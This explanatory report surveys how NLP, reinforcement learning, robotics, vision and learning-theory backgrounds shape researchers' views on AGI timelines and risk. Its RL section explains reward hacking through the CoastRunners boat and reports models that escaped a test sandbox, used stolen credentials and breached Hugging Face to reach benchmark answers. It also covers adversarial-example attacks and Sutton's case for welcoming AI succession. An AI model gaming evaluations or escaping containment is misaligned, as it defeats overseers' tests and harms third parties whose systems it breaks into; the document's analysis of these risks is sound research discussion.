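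In a keynote to the ACL in July 2026, the computational linguist Philip Resnik gave a different explanation for why the pendulum has not swung back. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he argued that its historical swings are "fundamentally broken" because power has become concentrated and the dominant methods need enormous resources. If only a few companies can afford to build leading models, and none of them tries linguistic structure at that scale, its absence from those models is weak evidence that it would not work. But those companies compete fiercely and would gain a great deal from any method that reduced their costs, so they have good reason to try linguistic structure if early results look promising.

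### Opinion after ChatGPT

ChatGPT changed some language researchers' minds, but not all. Potts had already changed his after GPT-3. Bender told Quanta Magazine that she believed the shift towards using chatbots for everything was a dead end. In her 2024 presidential address to the ACL, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, she argued that computational linguistics has its own questions, such as how languages differ and how they represent information.

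The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues suggest that some of the hostility to scaling was about its value as research rather than whether it would work. Few participants valued it highly as a research contribution. Several gave it low status because they saw it as a reliable recipe that was easy to follow once you had the hardware. One thought it useful for finding out what was possible but a bad way to reach the field's goals. A minority saw recent scaling as original research because it was difficult and produced surprising abilities.

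The best figures from after ChatGPT come from a survey by Højer and colleagues, in which 86% of computational linguists denied that current systems based on language models were intelligent, compared with 71% of all respondents. Answers differed significantly by research area. Asked about future systems built on similar technology, 40% of all respondents expected them to be intelligent, and answers no longer differed significantly by area. This second question is closer to a forecast of AGI, so the result is mild evidence that subfield affects how researchers judge today's models more than what they expect from later ones.

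Views also differed by career stage. About 77% of senior researchers denied that current systems were intelligent, whereas 48% of postdocs and 56% of students said that they were. Senior researchers' longer experience with older methods may have made them more sceptical, or students who entered the field after ChatGPT may have come because language models already impressed them.

Views on understanding may have shifted much less than the same survey seems to show. In 2022, language researchers split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. In the later survey, only about a third of respondents ticked understanding as something that current systems lack. However, 47% did not tick embodiment either, even though a chatbot has no body, so leaving a box blank evidently did not mean that the system had that quality.

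Changes in the field's membership make all such comparisons harder. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) tracked 4,181 established NLP authors. ACL venues published close to 80% of their tracked papers until 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Among new authors with at least three first-author papers on language, the proportion publishing mostly at general venues rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024.

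These authors may have moved for reasons other than a new belief in scaling. Jurgens estimated that a language paper gets 75–118% more citations at a general machine learning venue than it would at an ACL venue, which is a good reason to submit it there whatever one thinks about AGI. The Metasurvey's results covered only people who had recently published at ACL venues. If enthusiasts for scaling left in greater numbers than sceptics, a new survey with the same eligibility rule could find less support for scaling than in 2022 even if no individual had become more doubtful.

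## What do reinforcement learning and robotics teach the people who work in them?

Unlike language researchers, whose systems produce text, reinforcement learning (RL) researchers and roboticists work with systems that act. An RL researcher often sees a system earn a high reward while doing something nobody wanted, which is close to what the alignment argument predicts for highly intelligent systems. A roboticist more often sees a machine fail at something a toddler can do, which makes AGI look distant. Still, prominent people in both fields have drawn opposite conclusions from the same experience.

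### The reward loop

An RL system, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. After each action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a button press, and the reward the points gained since the last press.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible in total, even if that means giving up some reward now. Researchers often write the total as

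**G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …**

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the third reward is 10 points, it adds 0.81 × 10, or 8.1 points, to the total. Because chance affects what happens, the agent tries to maximise the expected total, which is the average over all the ways events could turn out.

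Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess program may get no reward until the game ends. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explained the usual solution, in which the program learns to predict the final result from each position. Capturing a piece raises the prediction, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it.

Many RL researchers also accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that rewards can represent any goal. Even if the hypothesis is true, someone still has to find the right reward for a given goal.

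### A boat race without a finish

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic, described an agent OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward finishing. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

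The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent stayed in the lagoon. If the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, a perfect race earns 400 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes five seconds and earns 30 points, the agent passes 400 points after 14 laps, or 70 seconds, and its score keeps rising until the game ends.

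DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses as much for going back as it gained for going forward. If the boat had gained a point for every metre nearer the finish and lost a point for every metre further away, a full circle would have earned nothing. That would have stopped the boat from circling, but someone would first have had to notice that it could score points by circling in the lagoon.

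### Why the alignment argument sounds familiar

An RL researcher who has seen a case like this already knows of a system that pursued the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant. In 2022, a language researcher was more likely to see a model fail because it wasn't good enough, and better models usually failed less. The boat failed because it was good enough at the game to time the targets, and a clumsier agent might have done better by simply following the course. Someone who learns from this kind of failure will be slower to assume that more capable systems behave better.

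That may be why only 30% of the RL researchers in the 97 interviews rejected the alignment argument, compared with 57% of the vision researchers. It would also explain why the two groups gave similar answers on the instrumental incentives argument. A typical game-playing agent cannot affect whether its program keeps running, and its designers stop and restart it many times a day. RL researchers see many examples of misdirected goals in their work but few of resistance to shutdown. This is only a plausible explanation, and each group had only about 20 people.

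The same experience can also be reassuring. The researcher sees the boat going in circles, changes the reward and trains the agent again, and nobody gets hurt. Many interviewees expected engineers to solve alignment during normal development, and the boat is a fair example of how they might do it. OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate people, asking people to rate its behaviour, or working out a common-sense reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei pointed out that these methods could fail too. An agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and then apply that lesson where the stakes are much higher.

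RL researchers who agree about the boat example can disagree about how dangerous the problem is, because they differ on whether people will still notice it and be able to correct it when the agent is much more capable and is acting outside a game.

### Reward hacking in language-model agents

*Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a much more harmful case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models spent a lot of computing power looking for a way out of their isolated test environment instead of solving the problems. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they reached a database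 containing the benchmark's solutions.

The post calls this one of the most egregious cases of reward hacking outside the laboratory. The models may have been looking for the solutions themselves, or only for information on how the scoring worked. Either way, they were trying to score well instead of doing the task. An evaluation measures a model without training it, so the models weren't maximising a reward in the formal sense. They may have behaved this way because earlier training had rewarded high scores on similar tasks.

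Many language researchers now use RL, so they see reward hacking in their own work too. If familiarity with reward hacking caused the 2022 gap in views between RL researchers and others, that gap should have narrowed since then.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of reward

RL researchers also inherit a view of what intelligence is. Sutton told Patel that he likes a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". On this view, a system that only describes the world, however well, lacks the goals that are essential to intelligence.

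Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger, for example, needs perception to pick out good nuts, planning and memory to store and find them, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. The reward hypothesis is that rewards can represent any goal. Silver and colleagues added the proposal that pursuing almost any single goal in a rich enough environment calls for general intelligence. The team, all of whom worked at DeepMind, also conjectured that a powerful enough RL agent could become an AGI.

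Their main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and no reward during the game. From that signal alone, it learned openings, tactics and ways of judging territory that earlier researchers had tried to program separately. But unlike running a hospital, Go has fixed rules and lets a computer practice by playing millions of games against itself.

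Silver and colleagues thought the choice of reward would hardly matter. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. They meant this as an argument about how ability arises, but someone worried about alignment could read the same passage as a description of the danger, since the agent becomes extremely capable while its only goal is still to collect pebbles.

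Other researchers objected to the theory itself. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) disputed that a single number is sufficient. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argued that reward maximisation fails to explain many of the abilities on the list, including language and imitation, and compared the theory to radical behaviourism and to the "economic man" of older economics. The hypothesis also implies little about when AGI will arrive. Natural selection took billions of years to produce human intelligence, so a researcher could fully accept *Reward is enough* and still expect AGI in 2200.

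Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, were more definite about timing. They believed that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for superhuman agents. They argued that developers had nearly used up the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that no person has made. They expected the next agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years. For example, AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

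They also wanted rewards to come from the world instead of from human judges. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. But the score in CoastRunners came from the agent's environment too. Heart rate is easy to measure but isn't quite what anyone wants, so the assistant could likewise learn to improve the measurement without improving the user's health.

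Silver and Sutton answered that the user's feedback would gradually adjust the reward, so people could correct an agent bent on making paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admitted that this would not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents worked independently for long periods. Their solution also requires the agent to leave the feedback alone, and anyone who accepts the instrumental incentives argument will doubt that it would.

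### An RL pioneer who doubts language models

Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He told Patel that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the outside world, so they get no feedback in normal use on whether they have done the right thing, and that they don't learn from surprises. He called language "just a small veneer on the surface" and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

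Patel's main objection was that companies can train a model on text and then with RL. Models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is mostly computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

This reply is less convincing for software. Language-model agents now work on long programming tasks by running their code and responding to the results, which Silver and Sutton counted as a step towards learning from experience. The claim that a language model is a bad starting point for such agents looks weaker than it did in 2025. The complaint that today's models don't keep learning on the job, as a squirrel or a new employee does, has held up better.

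The podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises Sutton's view as that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton is acting on this view. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was leaving Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

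These views don't make him a sceptic about AGI. In July 2026 he put the chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026). He would count as a doubter in a survey that asked only about scaling, but could well count as an optimist in one that asked about dates.

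### Expecting AGI but not catastrophe

Sutton also expects AI, or humans enhanced by it, to take over from ordinary humans. He gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

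Many people who fear catastrophe would accept all four, but Sutton encourages people to think positively about the result. He sees it as a great transition from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that someone has designed. In his view, humans can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He thinks humanity's record is poor enough that change is welcome, though he wants it to be voluntary and accepts that some outcomes would be bad.

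Patel was not persuaded. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He compared AI with the Russian Revolution, when someone who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was coming. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach AIs, and thought it presumptuous for people to insist that the future go their way.

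This disagreement is mostly about values. Two researchers could expect the same events, and one could rate the outcome "extremely bad" in a survey while the other rated it good. Researchers don't learn which rating is right by training agents to maximise reward.

### Moravec's paradox and embodied intelligence

Roboticists teach their students a different lesson. In Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, also from September 2025, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that the one thing to know about robotics is Moravec's paradox. The paradox is that tasks people find easy are hard for AI, and vice versa. Computers do calculus and play chess extremely well, but picking up an unfamiliar object, which people do without thinking, is still a research problem.

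The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s and proposed an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these skills very good and effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, built an approach to AI on similar reasoning. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers had been wrong to start with symbols and logic. Evolution had taken most of its time to produce animals that could move around and survive, which suggested to him that reasoning would be fairly simple once those abilities were in place. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, the next might make it wander, and another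 might send it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, without a central plan or a detailed internal map, because the robot could always look at the world again.

This is the tradition of embodied intelligence, which holds that intelligence develops from having a body and dealing with the physical world. Sutton's remark about the squirrel expresses a similar view, though Brooks designed his layers by hand and Sutton wants the agent to learn everything from experience. Someone trained in Brooks's tradition has a principled reason to discount a chatbot's fluency, because the chatbot has the part of intelligence that evolved recently but lacks the older part.

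### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. No comparable collection exists for robots, which need video paired with the exact motor commands that produced each movement. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, described the shortage in a 2025 Science Robotics editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view the words and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest dataset from people steering robots by remote control contained about one year of data.

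| Source of robot data | Amount | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| People steering robots remotely | About 1 year in the largest dataset | Slow, and needs skill and patience |
| Simulation | As much as computing power allows | Inaccurate about contact, friction and bending |
| Online video | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Hard to recover exact movements in three dimensions |
| Robots already at work | 22 years at Ambi Robotics | Covers only a few tasks |

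Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it works badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Goldberg remarked that, at current rates of data collection, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. This illustrates the size of the problem well but is a poor forecast, because the rate won't stay the same. If the total amount of data doubled every year, it would grow from one year's worth to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models did, and Levine told Patel that nobody knows whether they do. By his count, his company's data was only one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images together, though he stressed how hard such comparisons are. He thinks the total amount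 of data needed matters less than the amount needed to make robots good enough for paid work, which will produce more data.

### Mistakes in the physical world

A game-playing agent can crash a million simulated boats and use only electricity, but a robot that learns by trial and error breaks itself and other things. Sutton is involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing for this reason, as 金 (2026) reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. Its robots are meant to survive months of trial and error, which soon breaks ordinary robots because they are designed to carry out exact instructions.

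Long tasks also require very high reliability. If cooking dinner takes 100 steps and a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will cook the whole dinner without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To succeed at 99% of dinners, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000. A roboticist who is used to this arithmetic will not be very excited by a video of a robot cooking one dish well.

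How much harm a mistake does depends on the task, however. Levine pointed out to Patel that a parent might let a young child wash the dishes alone but would never let one learn to drive that way. A robot that folds a T-shirt badly can detect the mistake, try again and learn from it. According to Goldberg, Ambi's parcel-sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, which is acceptable in a warehouse.

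This experience could either raise or lower concern about catastrophic risk. Roboticists think about dangerous failures more than most researchers do, but their machines usually have a working emergency stop button, so they may find it harder to imagine a machine they could not switch off.

### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025, the main robotics conference, ICRA, ended with a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post about the event, calls this the biggest debate in the field. Goldberg moderated, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation*.

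In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for relying on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models only in controlled settings, and that nobody can write down equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability engineers previously had to program. He compared this to what had happened in language and vision.

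Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park wanted to keep the inductive biases that physics and biology provide, such as the laws of motion. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining models with data, since robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

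Language researchers had much the same argument about whether to build grammar into their systems, and so far those in favour have lost. Roboticists who favour learning from data can cite that history and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". But physics is a much more exact theory than any grammar, and language researchers did not have to wait for someone to collect their data, as roboticists do.

The two sides disagree less than a debate format suggests. Tedrake thought that robotics would probably need both data and models and might take decades. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win and questions only when. Until then, he recommends "good old-fashioned engineering", such as step-by-step methods for planning a movement, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots can collect the missing data while they work.

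### Robot models and driverless cars

The leading approach to general-purpose robots starts with a language model. Levine told Patel that his company's system combines an open Google model that handles text and images with a part that produces movements. Training on text and images gives the system general knowledge, such as what a slippery-floor sign means, that would be very expensive to teach with a robot. So Levine, who works in RL as well as robotics, relies on the kind of model that Sutton considers a bad starting point.

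By September 2025, these robots could fold laundry and try to clean a kitchen they had never seen. They sometimes did useful things that nobody had deliberately taught them. One picked up two T-shirts by accident and put the extra one back in the bin before folding the other. Levine called this the very beginning, but his median estimate for robots that can run a household by themselves was five years. According to the summary of *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with two of his colleagues, real-world use exposes limits that benchmarks don't. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026) still describes a massive shortage of training data, especially for handling objects.

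Driverless cars are much further along. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2025 Waymo, the company that grew out of it, was running robot taxis in several US cities.

A roboticist could cite Waymo as proof that going from a good demonstration to a working service takes well over a decade. Levine expects household robots to make that step faster, because machines perceive the world far better than they did in 2009 and most mistakes in a home aren't dangerous. Waymo is mixed evidence in the debate over data. Its cars learn from enormous amounts of driving, but Goldberg notes that the company also uses traditional engineering and has people guide the cars remotely when something unfamiliar happens.

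### Is slow progress in robotics evidence about AGI?

Whether slow progress in robotics delays AGI depends first on what AGI has to do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, including plumbing, so slow progress in robotics would delay it directly. Such slow progress would not necessarily delay AI that only has to outdo the best scientists at research, as in Field's survey, because scientists do much of that work at a computer.

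If AGI only has to do research, slow progress in robotics is evidence that AGI is far off only if it would be less likely when AGI is near. Moravec's paradox suggests that slow progress would be common in both cases. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far off, and expects slow progress in robotics with a probability of 80% if it is near and 90% if it is far off. Seeing slow progress should raise the probability they give to AGI being far off by only three percentage points, from 50% to 53%.

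Someone in Brooks's tradition would choose very different figures. If abstract thought depends on the skills of a body, machines without those skills should soon get stuck at intellectual work too. The evidence so far goes against that prediction, since language models have become excellent at mathematics and programming while robots still struggle with laundry.

The data gap may be a better reason for doubt. It is partly an accident of history, since people filled the internet with text and not with motor commands. But a child learns to handle cups and spoons in a few years, without anything like 100,000 years of examples. Language models also needed about that much material, and they succeeded because it was available. If AGI must do some work for which no comparable data exists, such as running a new kind of company or doing an experiment that nobody has tried, then systems that need this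 many examples could get stuck there too. The difficulty in robotics would then be an early sign of a general weakness.

Roboticists have not drawn a strong conclusion from slow progress in robotics about when human-level AI will arrive, at least in Walsh's 2017 survey, where their median forecast was only four years later than that of AI researchers. Slow progress in robotics is even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because AI agents can cause harm without a body, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

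## What do computer vision and learning theory teach the people who work in them?

Roboticists are still short of data, but computer vision researchers largely solved that problem for photographs around 2009. Three years later, they saw deep learning win its first big contest by a wide margin. They then spent a decade discovering odd ways in which the winning networks fail. Learning theorists found that the same networks worked far better than their theorems could explain.

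### ImageNet and AlexNet

A team led by Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet by collecting photographs from the web and paying online workers to check what each one showed. The collection grew to about 14 million images. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs learned from 1.2 million of these images and then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong.

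Most early entrants to the ImageNet image-recognition contest designed by hand the features their programs looked for, such as the direction of the edges in each patch of an image, and the programs learned only how to combine them. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network that learned the features too. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Yann LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger and was trained on far more data, using two fast graphics cards. By 2015 the winning error rate was under 4%, while a researcher who had practised the task managed about 5%.

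Vision researchers experienced Sutton's "bitter lesson" before most language researchers did. They also learned early that a superhuman score can mean little, because the networks that beat a person at the ImageNet contest had some strange weaknesses.

### How a panda becomes a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe. During training, a computer works out how the network's error would change with each of its internal weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, works out how the error would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it:

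**x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)**

Here x is the image, J is the error, and ∇ₓJ lists how J changes with each pixel value. The method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε. In the paper's best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after changes too small for a person to notice.

The attack works because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528. Suppose part of a network multiplies each one by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If ε is 0.007, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the attacker can choose the sign of each change so that together they move the total by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03.

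The standard defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. On a test with handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The defence usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and it may not help against a kind of change the designers didn't anticipate.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that the invisible changes are sometimes meaningful. They altered photographs of dogs, for example, until a network classified them as cats, then labelled them "cat", although people still saw dogs. A new network trained only on such mislabelled pictures did much better than chance on ordinary photographs. The first network had evidently been using patterns that help to tell cats from dogs but that people can't see.

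### Cats with elephant skin

In shortcut learning, a system learns a rule that works on the usual tests but fails in other conditions. Suppose nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass. Detecting grass will then reduce the training error almost as well as detecting cows, and may be easier to learn. The test photographs come from the same source, so their cows are on grass too, and the network gets a high score. Nobody notices the problem until the network fails to recognize a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach.

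Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested for one such shortcut by altering photographs so that objects had the texture of something else, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. When the team retrained ResNet-50 on images with randomised textures, so that texture no longer predicted the correct label, its figure rose to 81%.

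Scaling later reduced the bias towards texture without a training set designed for the purpose. In 2023, a Google team reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. A vision researcher who had treated the bias as a permanent limit of neural networks would have been proved wrong within about five years.

### Too brittle, or unsafe?

One researcher can look at these results and conclude that AGI is far away. She might say that a system that mistakes a panda for a gibbon hasn't learned what a panda is, and that high scores have hidden this before. A colleague can conclude that the same systems are dangerous, because companies will use them anyway, relying on tests that won't reveal their faults.

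Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, and a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time. It could therefore do well partly by recognising the hospital. The networks performed worse on X-rays from a hospital that was not in their training data.

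The two conclusions are compatible, but the first also assumes that a system with absurd weaknesses can't be extremely capable. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, is a counterexample. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to exploit it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. Brittleness is therefore rather weak evidence that powerful AI is far off.

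Of the vision researchers among the 97 interviewees, 57% rejected the alignment argument, although it might have seemed familiar to them because shortcut learning resembles reward hacking. They may not have made the connection because reward hacking, such as a boat circling a lagoon for points, looks like pursuit of the wrong goal, while a vision network that mislabels a cow just looks incompetent. The natural remedy for incompetence is more data and a better network. Nobody asked the interviewees whether they reasoned this way.

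### Perception before language

Many vision researchers also belong to a tradition that holds that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting. It overlaps with the embodied intelligence of roboticists such as Brooks, but has its own evidence from psychology. Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so the two saw nearly the same things. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth normally, but the carried kittens did so only after they had been free to move about in the light.

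Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, like Brooks, argues from the order of evolution. Language came last, so he thinks AI researchers who start with it are starting at the end. At a Stanford workshop in 2021, he called large language models "castles in the air" because nothing connected their words to the world. Li made a similar case in a 2025 essay on what she calls spatial intelligence, describing language models as "wordsmiths in the dark". She has founded a company, World Labs, to build models of three-dimensional worlds.

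LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, assuming about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about 20 megabytes a second. A large language model from 2024 learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that human-level AI will have to learn mainly from video and other sensory data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

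One objection is that people born blind grow up just as intelligent as everyone else, on far less data. This weakens LeCun's argument from byte counts more than Malik's argument about action, because blind people still have touch and movement. Another objection is that successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the 10¹⁵ bytes contain nothing new. LeCun replies that a system can learn from this repetition because it makes the next moment partly predictable.

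Some vision researchers doubt that text is so cut off from the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared how language models group captions with how vision models group the matching pictures. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, even though the two kinds had been trained separately. The researchers suggested that both were approaching the same description of reality. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they said they didn't know how much of the gap was noise.

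Researchers from this tradition disagree about catastrophic risk. LeCun has called talk of existential risk from AI "complete B.S.", and argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build in safe objectives. Two of the three people who made AlexNet disagree with him. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers and later put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, while Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Three famous researchers aren't a representative sample, but they reached different views of risk despite having much the same early experience with vision networks.

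### What a PAC guarantee covers

Learning theorists want to know when a system that has done well on past examples will do well on new ones. Leslie Valiant gave the question its standard form in 1984. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably"), the learner will choose a rule with an error rate of at most ε (the "approximately").

In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible rules, at least one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. The guarantee then holds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

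**m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε**

where |H| is the number of rules. Take a spam filter that chooses from a million rules. For 95% confidence of an error rate of at most 1%, it needs (13.8 + 3.0) ÷ 0.01, or about 1,682 emails. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of emails has less than a 1 in 20 million chance of getting all 1,682 right by luck. Even with a million such rules, the chance that any of them survives is below 5%.

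The number of emails needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the set to two million rules adds 69 emails. But the guarantee assumes that future emails come from the same source as the examples, so it no longer applies if spammers change their methods.

### Networks that can memorise anything

AlexNet's 60 million weights, stored as 32 bits each, allow 2 to the power of 1.92 billion different networks. By the formula, AlexNet would have needed nearly 9 billion examples to guarantee an error rate of even 15%, but it had 1.2 million.

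Theorists had better ways to measure the complexity of a set of rules than counting the rules, so they could hope that large networks were simpler than they looked. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, undermined much of that hope with a simple experiment. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A standard network still learned the assigned label for every training picture, but it got only about 10% of new pictures right, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training pictures perfectly, but it got about 86% of new ones right, even without the usual techniques to discourage memorising.

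A classical bound on the gap between training and test performance depends on the set of rules the model could learn and the number of training examples, which were the same in both runs. With random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound of this kind had to be at least that large. It therefore couldn't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

Theorists concluded that an explanation has to involve the data and the training method as well as the network's size. One line of work shows that the usual training method tends to find relatively simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Another gives a better guarantee for networks that turn out to be simple. If a trained network gets a million examples all right and compresses to 100,000 bits in a file format fixed in advance, the same formula guarantees an error rate of at most about 7%.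 A network that had memorised a million random labels in ten categories could not be compressed that far, because the labels alone take up more than three million bits.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used a related method to prove that a network's error on a simple digit task was at most about 16%, when its measured error was about 3%. This bound was loose but much better than the classical ones, which allowed for any error rate. Theorists still disagree about how much of deep networks' success they can explain. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that a family of standard proof techniques can't explain it, while Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that existing theory already explains most of it.

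### When nobody has a theorem

A theorist who hears that AI might cause a catastrophe will probably want to know which assumptions the claim depends on and what follows from them. Nobody can answer with a theorem about AGI, so one honest response is to be very unsure. When researchers in the 97 interviews were classified by how they described their own work, theorists were somewhat more likely than others to give a very wide range of dates for AGI.

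The other response is to set the claim aside until someone states it precisely, which may be why 56% of theorists rejected the alignment argument. But no one has proved that advanced AI will be safe either. PAC guarantees don't cover new conditions, and an AI with new capabilities would create such conditions. A theorist who demands proof only from people who are worried is treating safety as the default.

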